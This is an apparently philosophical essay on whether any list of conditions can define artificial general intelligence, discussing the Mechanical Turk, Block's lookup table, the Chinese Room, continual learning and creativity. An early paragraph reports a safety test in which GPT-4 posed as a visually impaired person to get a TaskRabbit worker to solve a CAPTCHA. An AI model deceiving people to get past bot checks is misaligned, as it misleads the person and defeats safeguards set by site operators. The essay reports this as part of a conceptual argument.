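A real example of such a machine is the Mechanical Turk, a mechanical man seated at a chessboard, which Wolfgang von Kempelen built in 1770 to impress Empress Maria Theresa of Austria. A chess master hidden inside operated it. It played chess against experienced opponents and reacted when they tried to cheat. It could also move a knight to every square of the board exactly once, and it used a letter board to answer questions about its age and marital status in English, French and German. Kyambadde (2023), in *Replicating cognitive self-sufficiency to realize computational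 self-sufficiency in Artificial General Intelligence models*, points out that it solved problems in at least three domains and coped with the unexpected, so on its behaviour alone it qualified as a general intelligence.

If the Turk includes the chess master hidden inside, it meets all five conditions but isn't artificial. If it doesn't include him, it is just machinery and meets none of them. The Turk therefore doesn't refute the list, but it shows that you need to decide what belongs to a system before you test it.

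It can also be hard to tell whether modern software has completed a task itself. *The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) describes a safety test in which GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps bots off a website. With some hints from the testers, it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, where people do small jobs for pay, and pretended to be a person with poor eyesight. The worker solved the puzzle. You could say that GPT-4 succeeded by using the worker as a resource, or that it failed and the worker succeeded.

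### Five ways to pass an exam

Kyambadde uses an algebra exam to work out what an intelligent system needs besides the right output. The exam is multiple choice, with a pass mark of 80%. Johnny, who has missed every algebra lesson, passes it in several ways.

| How Johnny passes | What is wrong | What Kyambadde requires |
|---|---|---|
| He guesses without reading the questions | His answers have nothing to do with the questions | Relevant input |
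| He picks whichever of the letters A to E he sees first in the question, and gets lucky | His method isn't the reason he passed | An appropriate function, which deserves the credit for the result |
| He uses the same rule, and the examiner happens to have hidden the answers that way as a joke | The rule will fail on anyone else's exam | A function that is reliable across the subject |
| He uses the same rule, and this examiner will set every algebra problem he ever meets | The rule is useless if the examiner presents the problems differently | A function that he can adjust to new contexts |
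| A camera in his glasses sends the questions to Sandy, who is good at algebra and tells him the answers through an earpiece | Sandy did the work | Self-sufficiency |

Kyambadde adds three conditions to the right output: relevant input, an appropriate function and self-sufficiency. A function here is whatever turns the input into the output. He considers all four jointly sufficient for intelligence. For general intelligence, the system must also be able to acquire solutions to new problems by itself.

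The guessing case threatens the original list less than it seems to. If the exam has ten questions with five options each, about one guesser in 13,000 will pass. With twenty questions, about one in 72 million will. A second exam from a different examiner would also expose most versions of the letter rule. These cases show that a single result can be poor evidence of ability. But Johnny doesn't meet the human-level condition, because it requires an ability across most cognitive tasks and he never had one.

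With the earpiece, though, Johnny will pass any algebra exam as long as Sandy is listening, so harder questions won't reveal that he can't do algebra. To discover that, you have to find out where the answers come from. He could still owe a real ability to someone else. If Sandy had taught him algebra last year, he would still be relying on her teaching, but he could now solve a new problem while she was asleep.

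Kyambadde thinks the Turk had relevant input and an appropriate function, since the chess master watched the board and played well, but lacked self-sufficiency. He says the same would be true if the master had operated the machine by remote control, or had foreseen every possible situation and programmed a response to each. The programmed version is the most interesting because it has no person in the system.

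### A machine that looks up every reply

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine of this kind in 1981. It takes part in a typed conversation that lasts up to an hour. The programmers prepare it as follows:

1. They list everything a judge could type first.
2. They write one sensible reply to each, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. They list everything the judge could type next, write a reply to each, and continue until the hour is up.

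The resulting tree of conversations is enormous, but it is finite because a person can type only so much in an hour. During the test, the machine finds the branch that matches the conversation so far and prints the next line. It can reply sensibly to anything, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". The programmers thought of all its replies in advance, including any clever puns.

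The same trick could in principle work for a robot. If its senses have limited resolution, like a camera with a fixed number of pixels, it could receive only finitely many sequences of inputs in a lifetime, and the programmers could write a response to each one. The robot might say that it wanted to learn the violin and then practise for years. From the outside, it would seem to meet all five conditions.

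One reply is that the robot fails the first condition. If reasoning is a process of drawing conclusions, then finding the right branch of a tree isn't reasoning. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the condition harder to test. Hendrycks and colleagues award points for reasoning based on correct answers, and the robot would get full marks.

Block allows that intelligence can work differently than it does in humans. He would count Martians as intelligent if they wrote good journal articles using very different mental processes. He also thinks that if engineers give a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, what it does with them is its own achievement rather than theirs, just as a child's intelligence isn't really its parents'.

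Block uses an example to show that he isn't just changing the meaning of "intelligent". A man called Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, with black against one and white against the other, and uses each grandmaster's moves against the other. Jones is bound to get one point from the two games, an excellent score for an amateur, but once you know his method you stop thinking he is a genius.

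The obvious objection to Block's machine is that it would be too large to build. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine only has to be conceivable, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

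This is a good answer if good conversation is a constitutive criterion, but it barely affects the use of conversation as evidence. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers is far too small to store the table, so if it converses well it must be doing something else. Block suspects that a smaller table and some conversational tricks might be enough to match most people, who get bored and misread things in a long test. But nobody has shown that such tricks would work across most cognitive tasks.

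McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, challenges the toaster comparison. Suppose scientists eventually write a program that accurately models a human mind. Software engineers often make programs faster by storing results instead of calculating them each time. If they automated such transformations and took them far enough, they could in principle turn the program into Block's table, without anyone having to think up Aunt Bertha's replies. McDermott argues that if the original program had thoughts, we should be willing to say that the table does too, which would be an optimised version of the program with a shorter lifespan.

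He also notes that the table would have to store when to print each character. Aunt Bertha would presumably take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and a judge might notice if the machine didn't.

In Block's version, the intelligence belongs to the programmers. McDermott's argument removes them but doesn't settle whether the table itself is intelligent. A table of 100 sums could replace a program that adds two single digits and give the same answers, but looking up 7 + 8 isn't adding. The adding happened when someone filled in the table. If the same is true of Aunt Bertha, the thinking happened before the conversation began, and the judge is talking to something like an elaborate recording.

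### The Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle published another famous counterexample in 1980. In it, a woman who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. She looks up the symbols in the book and passes out the symbols it tells her to. These are excellent answers, but she doesn't understand them or the questions. Searle concluded that a computer can't understand Chinese just by running a program, since she does everything the computer would do.

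Like the Turk, the room has a person inside. The chess master's skill produced the Turk's moves, but the woman in the room contributes only patience and the ability to follow rules, so a simple machine could replace her. The room as a whole is therefore more plausibly self-sufficient than the Turk was. It could also compute its answers instead of looking them up, so it need not share the weakness of Block's table.

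The best-known response is the systems reply, which holds that the woman is only one part of the system. Nobody expects a single neuron to understand Chinese, and the combination of woman, rulebook and notes may understand it even though she doesn't. Searle answered that she could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in her head. She would then contain the entire system and still not know what the symbols meant. Supporters of the systems reply can say that her head would contain two systems, one of which understands Chinese but can't explain the symbols to her in English. This sounds strange, but the idea of memorising such a large rulebook is also strange.

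Searle's Chinese room seems to reason and perform at human level, at least in writing. It has no obvious goals, though it could control a robot. Searle thinks it lacks understanding, which isn't one of the five conditions. So the room is a counterexample to their sufficiency only if general intelligence requires a kind of understanding that doesn't show in what a system can do. Someone who defines AGI as Gubrud did, without requiring consciousness, could agree with Searle about the room and still count it as AGI. Searle's argument was about whether programs have minds, and a machine could do a hospital's research, diagnosis and teaching whether or not it had a mind.

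### The start button

Calderonio designed his thought experiment to have nobody inside. In a fully automated factory, someone presses a button, and robots assemble, paint and test a car. One day a part is missing, so the robots make a replacement from other parts and change the design, producing a working car that nobody planned.

Calderonio denies that the robots decided to do this, because they were carrying out a program that allowed for adaptation and would have done nothing if nobody had pressed the button. He then imagines a factory that can make any object. He grants that this factory has generality, but he thinks it executes tasks and doesn't perform actions, because someone still has to start it and tell it what to make.

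The general factory could meet all three capability conditions, and it forms subgoals, such as making the replacement part. But someone else chooses its final goals, so on a strict reading it doesn't meet the motivational conditions. It is therefore a counterexample only to the sufficiency of the three capability conditions, and only if AGI has to be an agent. Calderonio takes this requirement from the definitions he surveys, and anyone who thinks an Oracle could be AGI will reject it.

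Calderonio also makes the stronger claim that a system which depends on a start button can't be an agent, however adaptable it is. People respond to triggers too, but he thinks they can override them. An alarm clock may wake a man automatically, but he can choose to stay in bed. A programmer could give the factory a rule that made it refuse orders at random, but Calderonio thinks the refusal would express the programmer's will.

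The button seems less important than Calderonio suggests. Another robot could be added to find out what the town needs, choose the next product and press the button. Someone would then have to start the factory only once, and it would run for decades. If a paramedic restarts a man's heart, the man is still an agent, even though everything he does afterwards depends on that intervention. Calderonio could reply that the robot chooses according to a program that someone else wrote. But that objection, like Jaeger's, is to motives that come from outside, and it would apply equally to a factory that had always been running.

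### Five programs in a box

A list of conditions can also go wrong when different parts of a system meet different conditions. Imagine a box that contains:

- a program that proves theorems
- thousands of narrow programs that between them match humans at most cognitive tasks
- a trading program that always makes the best available bet
- a program that writes down new goals
- a robot vacuum cleaner that heads for its charger whenever its battery is low

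Something in the box meets each condition, if you aren't too strict about motivation. But it doesn't follow that any one thing meets them all. If Cᵢ(*p*) means that *p* meets condition *i*, the difference is between

∀*i* ∃*p* Cᵢ(*p*), meaning that for every condition something meets it, and

∃*p* ∀*i* Cᵢ(*p*), meaning that some one thing meets every condition.

A defender of the list can insist on the second formula, but someone might reply that the box itself is the one thing the formula requires. We often credit a whole with what its parts do. For example, a woman digests her lunch because her stomach does, so perhaps the box reasons because the theorem prover does.

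Kyambadde considers a simpler case, his own computer. It can do as many kinds of task as he has programs for, and he could always install more, but he thinks it plainly isn't AGI because other people solved the problems. He therefore requires a system to acquire new skills itself. He applies this requirement strictly, and considers even MuZero's generality narrow. The DeepMind program learned 57 Atari video games, as well as chess, Go and shogi, without being given the rules in advance, but he thinks what it learned in these simplified settings wouldn't transfer to a more complex one.

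Adding the ability to learn wouldn't turn the box into one intelligent system, though. Suppose a new program learns that a guest is allergic to peanuts, but the program that plans the menus doesn't receive this information and puts satay on the menu. The guest would end up in hospital even though the box now has the ability to learn.

The box lacks integration. Its parts would have to use one another's results, so that it was motivated to pursue the goals it formed and its reasoning helped it reach them. You could test a system for integration by giving it information in one setting and checking whether its behaviour changes in another, a test the box would fail.

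It's hard to say how much integration to require. People don't have it completely; a doctor may smoke despite knowing the risks. Companies have quite a lot. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, point out that most tests for AGI assume that intelligence belongs to an individual, whereas Nick Bostrom also considers the intelligence of firms, academic communities and countries. If a company consisted of specialised AI agents that shared information well, it might pass the test for integration even though none of its agents was general. Drexler's collection of services could qualify in the same way. A customer might not care whether this was one AGI or a thousand narrow systems, but a regulator who wanted to license each AGI would have to decide.

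Requiring integration also doesn't exclude Block's robot. If you mention a peanut allergy at noon, the robot will avoid peanuts at dinner because its programmers anticipated that case.

### Whether the repairs ever end

You could add a condition to exclude Block's machine. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote that intelligence has to avoid an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work, say by ten. So perhaps a system is intelligent only if it produces sensible responses without such an explosion.

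Block objects that accepting this repair means accepting his main point, because the repair is a condition on what happens inside the machine. He also objects that the condition is ambiguous. If a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, a cleverly compressed table might qualify, but if it has to avoid the explosion completely, humans might not.

Block's remaining objection is a new counterexample, in which a computer calculates the movements of every particle in your body and uses the results to make a robot do whatever you would do. The computer needs no giant table, and it can continue for years by solving the same equations. Block thinks it isn't intelligent, because when you are doing philosophy it is only calculating the paths of particles. He concludes that if you keep adding conditions to exclude particular cases, you can never be sure that nobody will think of another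 counterexample.

This example is less convincing than the table, because the calculation has something corresponding to each step of whatever brain process produces your thoughts. Šprogar (2025), in *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence*, cites a similar reply to Searle, that a system which reproduced the causal workings of the brain's cortex could have the same cognitive mechanisms. Someone who accepts this reply will think that a condition excluding Block's computer would exclude a real general intelligence. So people who agree about the table may still not agree on a final list of conditions, because they disagree about which cases it should exclude.

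Requiring a working copy of a human brain would make the conditions sufficient, but it would also exclude Block's Martians and probably every AI that anyone is trying to build. A definition has to exclude systems that only appear intelligent while including intelligent systems that work very differently from humans, and there is no guarantee that any finite list of conditions does both.

### Clusters and contested concepts

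Perhaps AGI can't be defined by a list of necessary and sufficient conditions. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) describes the classical theory of concepts, on which every concept has such conditions and everything either falls under it or doesn't. On a cluster view, by contrast, something falls under a concept if it has enough of a group of typical properties, none of which is essential.

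On one version of the cluster view, any four of the five conditions are enough for AGI. No single condition is then necessary, so a machine that never forms goals could qualify, as could one that falls short of human level. But a system that meets all five would also qualify, so this version supports the claim that the five are jointly sufficient. The cluster view threatens that claim only if the cluster contains other properties, such as learning or understanding, and a system could meet all five conditions while lacking too many of those.

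The philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of an essentially contested concept is a bigger challenge. Gallie thought that some concepts, such as those in politics, art and morality, lead to genuine disputes that no argument can settle. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* attributes this to the way such concepts combine description with appraisal. It finds several of Gallie's marks in "intelligence", which is a term of praise, has many components, is open to revision and has rival users who know that others use it differently. Gallie also required the rivals to share an agreed example. The paper leaves open whether they do, though humans are an obvious candidate.

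When researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 in 2023, people largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) gives a more ordinary explanation, attributing much of the confusion to people using different definitions without saying so. But stating a definition doesn't always end the dispute. Chen and colleagues stated theirs, and commenters at Daily Nous still argued that it was the wrong one. This is some evidence that people care how the word is defined, though it doesn't show that they could never agree. Pennanen (2021), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, judges that attempts to prove that any concepts of Gallie's kind exist have arguably failed.

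Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, which means that, like health, it both describes and evaluates. To say what counts as intelligent, you have to decide which behaviour is worth having. To define AGI, you also have to decide which technology is worth building.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find such decisions throughout the definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter prioritises economically valuable work. One proposed test requires a machine to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Another, from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires it to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee. Defining intelligence as skill at reaching given goals favours machines that can't question the goals their designers chose. The researchers don't consider the lack of agreement a defect, because people have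 different values and should be able to argue about them.

Intelligence is a thick concept, but that doesn't rule out sufficient conditions for it. Health is also a thick concept, and an airline can specify what makes someone healthy enough to fly a plane. People may dispute whether the standard is fair, but once they agree on its purpose, they can at least discuss whether the conditions serve it.

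4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025) quotes a more radical view from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. She compares general intelligence to phlogiston and says it doesn't refer to anything real. If Vallor is right, a system could meet all five conditions, and calling it generally intelligent would explain nothing more about it.

### Definitions for a purpose

Someone who proposes a definition as a tool can accept much of this, because such a definition, like Carnap's explications, should be judged by how well it serves its purpose. Meredith Ringel Morris, for example, told Scientific American that people appreciate DeepMind's levels of AGI as a "very practical, empirical definition".

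Whether Block's robot is a problem therefore depends on what the conditions are used for. For a government forecasting when machines will be able to do most jobs, the robot is not a problem, because it would put just as many people out of work if it did those jobs by looking up its movements in a table. But a university deciding whether to credit a machine with a discovery would care a great deal that the programmers had written the discovery into the table.

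Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn that a purpose can bring in values without anyone noticing. Morris and colleagues want a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress, but the best language for one of these purposes might not be best for the others. Someone worried about extinction and someone worried about unfair hiring software would also want to measure different risks. Definitions can still be stipulated despite this problem, but their purpose should be stated precisely.

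One compromise, proposed in *From Scientific Controversies to Structured Understandings* (2026), is to define a disputed concept by a core that everyone accepts as necessary, plus the options on which they still differ. For AGI, the core might be competence across many kinds of task, with goals, motivation and a body among the options. People could then say which options they were assuming. But because the core conditions are only necessary, they could be used to rule out a system as AGI but not to confirm that it is one.

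### Twelve requirements that claim less

Šprogar's test battery deliberately stops at that point. It has twelve requirements, which he considers necessary for human-level general intelligence but not sufficient. They concern basic learning, with no language or exams. The system receives a stream of signals, each consisting of ten ones and zeros, and has to predict the next one. Among other things, it must:

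- start without any knowledge of its environment
- adjust when a pulse that used to come every seventh step starts coming every eighth
- recognise a familiar sequence when one digit is wrong
- apply a rule to a signal it has never seen

In the last of these tests, the system receives patterns that move one place to the right at each step. It then receives 0001001000 for the first time and should predict 0000100100.

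Specialised programs can meet many of the requirements individually, so Šprogar insists that a system meet all twelve. Most of the tests use random signals, and the system has to pass each of these tests 5,000 times without failure.

Even so, he built a fake by combining a small neural network with some statistics about which signals follow which, a switch between the two and a built-in preference for explaining changes as sideways shifts. After he adjusted it in response to its failures, it passed all twelve tests, though he says it isn't intelligent in any meaningful sense. He therefore thinks a pass means something only if the developers didn't know the tests, and nobody has yet reported such a pass.

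An unintelligent system that faked its way through the tests would refute a claim that passing them is sufficient for AGI, but not Šprogar's claim that the requirements are necessary, since an unintelligent system can have some of the properties that intelligence requires. Oddly, he writes that his hypothesis would be false if a narrow system really satisfied all twelve requirements, rather than just passing the tests. That would show only that the requirements aren't sufficient, which he already accepts.

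A general intelligence that fails a requirement would refute the claim that the requirement is necessary. Large language models learn from huge amounts of text before anyone tests them, which Šprogar says violates the assumption behind his first requirement, an uninformed start. If these models are generally intelligent, as Chen and colleagues claim, they are a counterexample to the necessity of that requirement.

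## Further properties that later accounts add

When a system seems to meet a list of conditions for AGI but people still feel it lacks something, they often add the missing property to the list. The most common additions are lasting memory, efficient use of data and energy, the ability to create new explanations, a body, and symbols whose meaning comes from the world, perhaps through feelings. Each could be part of what AGI is or only a way to build it.

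In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) compares some of this to a shell game, in which people dismiss whatever AI did last and promise to be impressed by the next thing. That criticism is fair when someone invents a requirement only after a machine has met the old ones, but several of these requirements are older than the machines, so it doesn't apply to them.

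### Lasting memory and learning after deployment

Hendrycks and colleagues include a memory requirement in their definition of AGI, and GPT-5 got no points for storing new memories. Developers normally freeze a language model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, before they release it. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, point out that an agent built on such a model can solve a hard problem today and have to start from scratch when the same problem comes up tomorrow. A memory requirement excludes such agents, however well they do in a single session.

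*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) attributes the fact that current language models hardly change after release to catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task makes a system worse at old ones. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) adds a practical reason for freezing models. Safety reviews, benchmark reports and integration tests all apply to one particular set of weights, so a model loses its certification when its weights change. This second reason tells us little about ability, because a model that is kept frozen to preserve its certification may still be quite capable of learning.

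In *The Secret is Out*, Voss calls the ability to integrate new knowledge on the fly the most fundamental requirement for AGI, though he runs a company that builds systems to do this. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes learning after release as the path to AGI, and so as a means of reaching it rather than part of its definition. The paper's reason is that the world and its tasks keep changing. This could also support including such learning in the definition, since a system that never updated would be good at fewer and fewer things.

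*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) provides a test. A system learns *K* tasks in a fixed order, and testers measure its accuracy on every task before it starts and after each stage. If R(*i*, *k*) is its accuracy on task *k* after *i* stages, then

backward transfer = the average of R(*K*, *k*) − R(*k*, *k*) over every task except the last, and

forward transfer = the average of R(*k* − 1, *k*) − R(0, *k*) over every task except the first.

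Suppose a system studies French, then bookkeeping, then chemistry. By the end, its French score has dropped from 80% to 50% and its bookkeeping score from 70% to 66%. Backward transfer is the average of these changes, −17 points. Earlier lessons can also help with subjects the system hasn't studied. If French alone raised its bookkeeping score from 20% to 22%, and the first two subjects raised its chemistry score from 10% to 16%, forward transfer is the average gain, +4 points. *Physical AI* (2026) similarly recommends judging robots by both what they gain on new tasks and what they retain.

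The test works the same way whether a system changes its weights, rewrites its instructions or keeps notes. The researchers tried eight methods on one small model, with lessons in tool use, finance and biology. A method that rewrites the model's instructions improved its finance results by almost 40%, but nearly all that gain disappeared after the biology lessons. Only one method, in which the previous version of the model teaches the next, finished with all three scores at or above where they started. But methods of that kind were slow to replace outdated facts. The researchers conclude that changing the instructions is not enough in most settings.

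A model can still achieve a lot with notes. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem of The Memory Company gave frozen models an external memory that turns each episode into rules in plain language. Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 both succeeded more often as the memory filled up, but didn't improve without it. Hendrycks and colleagues might call this a contortion that hides a weakness. But if a system writes its own notes and consults them without help, they seem as much a part of it as its weights. A better objection is that some knowledge, such as how to play the violin, is hard to write down.

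Cases of amnesia suggest that general intelligence doesn't strictly require lasting memory. In 1953 a surgeon removed part of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, and for his remaining 55 years he could form almost no new memories of events. He could still hold a conversation, do crosswords and score above average on intelligence tests. He even got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although he didn't remember having practised. His case shows that someone can lose most of their ability to learn and still be generally intelligent. It isn't evidence that general intelligence could exist with no learning at all, because he had 27 years of experience to draw on and could still learn some skills. But he couldn't have been relied on to run a project that took months, so a definition of AGI based on doing people's jobs has good reason to require memory.

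### Economy of data and energy

Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser in September 2026 that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to train on the whole internet or use vast computing power to answer the simplest query. He wants to exclude systems that seem general only because their training data covers nearly everything. Chollet's measure of how efficiently a system acquires skills has a similar purpose.

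Language models learn from far more words than people do. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day for 20 years would take in about 220 million words. A model trained on 10 trillion words would have had over 45,000 times as many. This comparison ignores what people inherit, which *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) treats as the counterpart of knowledge that developers build into a model. But the human genome would fit into less than a gigabyte, which is far too small to store that much text. If evolution explains the gap, it probably does so by having given people a very good way to learn.

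Bach asks for a system that is much more compact than a human, has read far less, and learns and reasons much better. This is plainly too strong as a necessary condition for general intelligence, because every human fails it. It makes more sense as a description of what good AGI research should eventually produce.

A weaker condition is that a system learn from about as little data as people do. This is more plausible than a similar condition on energy, because sometimes more data doesn't exist. If only thirty people have ever had a disease, a doctor who can learn from thirty cases can do something that a system needing thirty thousand can't. Energy use mostly affects cost, since running the same model on a more efficient chip wouldn't make it any cleverer.

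Both kinds of economy are easy to measure, but they have to be combined with breadth. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. It scores nearly 4,000 times as many points per dollar as a model that solves every puzzle for a dollar each. The program can also rediscover some equations from noisy data, but it can't discuss a novel or plan a holiday, and its creators present it only as a proof of concept.

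### Creating new explanations

In "Creative Blocks", an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, the physicist David Deutsch argues that the ability to create new explanations is what distinguishes people. They do this by conjecture and criticism, which means guessing, looking for faults in the guess and trying again. Deutsch makes this ability part of the definition of AGI to exclude programs that only search for the best way to meet a standard somebody else has fixed.

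Deutsch considers an explanation good if it is hard to vary. The ancient Greeks attributed winter to the grief of a goddess whose daughter was in the underworld, but a different goddess with a different sorrow would have explained it just as well. The modern explanation is harder to vary, because changing the tilt of the Earth's axis gives the wrong seasons. *Applying Deutsch’s concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020) calls generating such explanations a key challenge on the way to AGI.

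In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) argues that no fixed test could identify an AGI, because an AGI would be free to reject the test's goal. An AGI that could learn to win at chess, for example, could also refuse to play or give up a winning position for a more interesting one. Even in a school exam that tested disobedience, he notes, students who didn't turn up would deserve extra credit.

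Deutsch has nevertheless accepted one possible demonstration of general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked him about a future model that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing. His answer is consistent with his position if the achievement is only evidence of general intelligence. No human has solved quantum gravity either, so a model's failure to do so would show very little.

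An interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast raised the case of people with limited abilities. In one literacy survey, more than a fifth of American adults were at the lowest level, at which people can't perform tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. If these adults couldn't come up with the theory of quantum computing, perhaps not everyone has the ability Deutsch describes. Deutsch could answer that people may have the ability without using it, since he thinks prehistoric people could create explanations even though they made almost no progress for hundreds of thousands of years. But if people can have the ability without making discoveries, a machine's lack of discoveries shouldn't be treated as strong evidence that it lacks the ability.

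Goertzel told Musser that Astra only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Two months later, in November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". So AI no longer does only what experts could have done more slowly.

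It is less clear whether this took the kind of creativity Deutsch has in mind. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs, and the checks succeeded within a day. But the mathematician Kevin Buzzard remarked that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to give people insight, and that AI's proofs haven't. Oddly, that definition seems to imply that Claude's work will become a proof if mathematicians later extract a clear explanation from the code. It seems better to say that Claude helped to prove the theorem and that nobody has explained it yet.

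Mathematicians also disagree about how novel the proof's ideas are. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof apparently needed no new kind of mathematics, and compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's brute-force search at chess. The mathematician Yates (2026) prefers a comparison with Move 37, a famously surprising move by AlphaGo, in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Torres (2026) links to number theorists discussing what the proof's new ideas could open up, in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. These views conflict less than they seem to, because a proof can contain new ideas without founding a new field.

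Calling the process a search doesn't settle much either, since Deutsch agrees with a commenter on LessWrong's discussion of *Creative blocks* that all creativity involves search in a broad sense. He adds that people also create and revise the objective as they go. Alpöge and Claude had a fixed objective, a proof of a known statement that Lean would accept. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) observes that people still set the agenda, though they sometimes give little guidance after that. OpenAI got most of the 377 results it released in October from a single prompt each. In *A beginning for mathematics*, the mathematician Daniel Litt (2026) describes AI as resolving major open questions autonomously, but this autonomy is operational. If Deutsch also requires a machine to choose its own problems, he is adding a condition about goals to one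 about creativity, and the mathematical results meet only the condition about creativity.

Some evidence also suggests that AI can invent new ways to represent a problem. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was impressed that Astra devised its own compact notation for unfamiliar games, which recorded where the parts were and what each control did. However, he wondered how robust the ability was. Nobody else needed this notation, but a condition requiring ideas new to humanity would exclude most people.

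### A body

Mumuni and Mumuni think AI needs embodiment, grounded symbols, an understanding of cause and effect, and memory to reach general intelligence. They present these as principles for building AGI, but their account of what AGI is also mentions controlling movement, so they treat a body both as a means to AGI and as part of its definition. A machine without a body might be able to describe how to carry a full cup of tea upstairs but not notice that the tea was about to spill. One test would be to put a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen and ask it to make something.

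Studies of brain damage give some support to the idea that language isn't enough. Musser reports that people can lose the ability to understand or speak words and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Human reasoning must therefore rest on something besides language. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google accepts this about people, but thinks that language models are different because their reasoning and their language aren't separate. If he is right, intelligence can develop in a different way than it did in people.

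The Irish writer Christopher Nolan is a harder case than Stephen Hawking for the view that intelligence develops through moving about and handling things, because Nolan never had an able body to learn from. Cerebral palsy left him unable to speak or control his limbs from birth. He typed with a stick strapped to his forehead while his mother held his head, and he won the Whitbread Book of the Year award for 1987.

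Nolan's case shows that a mind needs much less control of a body than one might expect. It doesn't show that a mind needs no contact with the world, because Nolan could see, hear and feel, and people responded to what he did. A mind must still act on something and learn from the response, which software agents already do.

### Grounded meaning and felt states

A system that has only received text knows how words relate to each other, but some philosophers doubt that it knows what any of them mean. In Searle's Chinese Room, the symbols mean something to the people outside but not to the woman who looks them up. Kyambadde thinks that ordinary computers similarly depend on people for meaning, much as Johnny depended on Sandy in the algebra exam. He proposes two design principles to end this dependence.

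The Analog Principle concerns where meaning comes from. A clock's hands copy the movement of a shadow on a sundial, which follows the sun, so the number 12 comes to stand for the middle of the day. In Lord Kelvin's more elaborate tide machine, each of ten wheels copied one influence on the tides, and shafts carried their motion to gears that could draw a year's tides in under four hours. In both machines, something that varies continuously with the world passes on its structure to items the machine can use to calculate. Digital computers have no such wheels, and programmers now assign the meanings.

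Kyambadde argues that qualitative states, such as the experience of tasting salt or feeling the weight of a book, play the same role in people as the wheels. We can tell these states apart, and they vary continuously with what causes them. The principle also allows for mistakes. For example, a faulty tape can distort a lecture, and a sheep may always look like a goat from a certain angle.

Under the Internal Model Principle from control engineering, a system that controls itself needs an internal model of whatever affects it. For Kyambadde, our sense of having a body and being able to choose serves as this model. The system uses the model to distinguish itself from its surroundings, keep track of both and make choices. A tick, for instance, can detect butyric acid from a mammal's skin, tell where it is coming from and move towards it.

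Kyambadde combines the two principles in AGENT-bot, an imaginary microscopic robot. Its world is getting colder because most of the objects that appear there are cold triangles. The robot has to warm this world, and nobody can help it once it is inside.

| Object | Temperature | Effect of contact |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle | Below 0°C | The triangle disappears and the robot loses energy |
| Square | 0 to 50°C | The robot gains energy and the square becomes a triangle |
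| Circle | Above 50°C | The circle damages the robot and becomes a square |

AGENT-bot turns the heat it senses into light, which is brighter for hotter objects, and sorts the objects by brightness. It represents its own condition with pulses, which are slow when all is well, dots and dashes when energy is low, and rapid when it is damaged. It learns by trial and error whether to approach, retreat or stay put, with rewards for warming its world and punishments for losing energy or health. When it is in good condition, it will probably learn to hunt triangles, and when its energy is low, it should look for squares.

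Kyambadde calls this a minimum viable product and doesn't claim that it is a complete AGI. He suggests that it could use some of what it learned in another environment. Its purpose is to demonstrate the self-sufficiency that his definition requires, and the two principles are means of achieving that self-sufficiency.

The light seems to add very little to this design, since a heat sensor's voltage already rises and falls with the temperature, and the robot could use that voltage directly and behave the same way. Kyambadde deliberately lets the analog take any form, so that a machine needn't have human experiences. But a phone with a camera also seems to satisfy the Analog Principle, because the charge in each pixel varies with the light that reaches it. The principle may exclude a program that has only ever received text, but it won't exclude the many models that take in images and sound.

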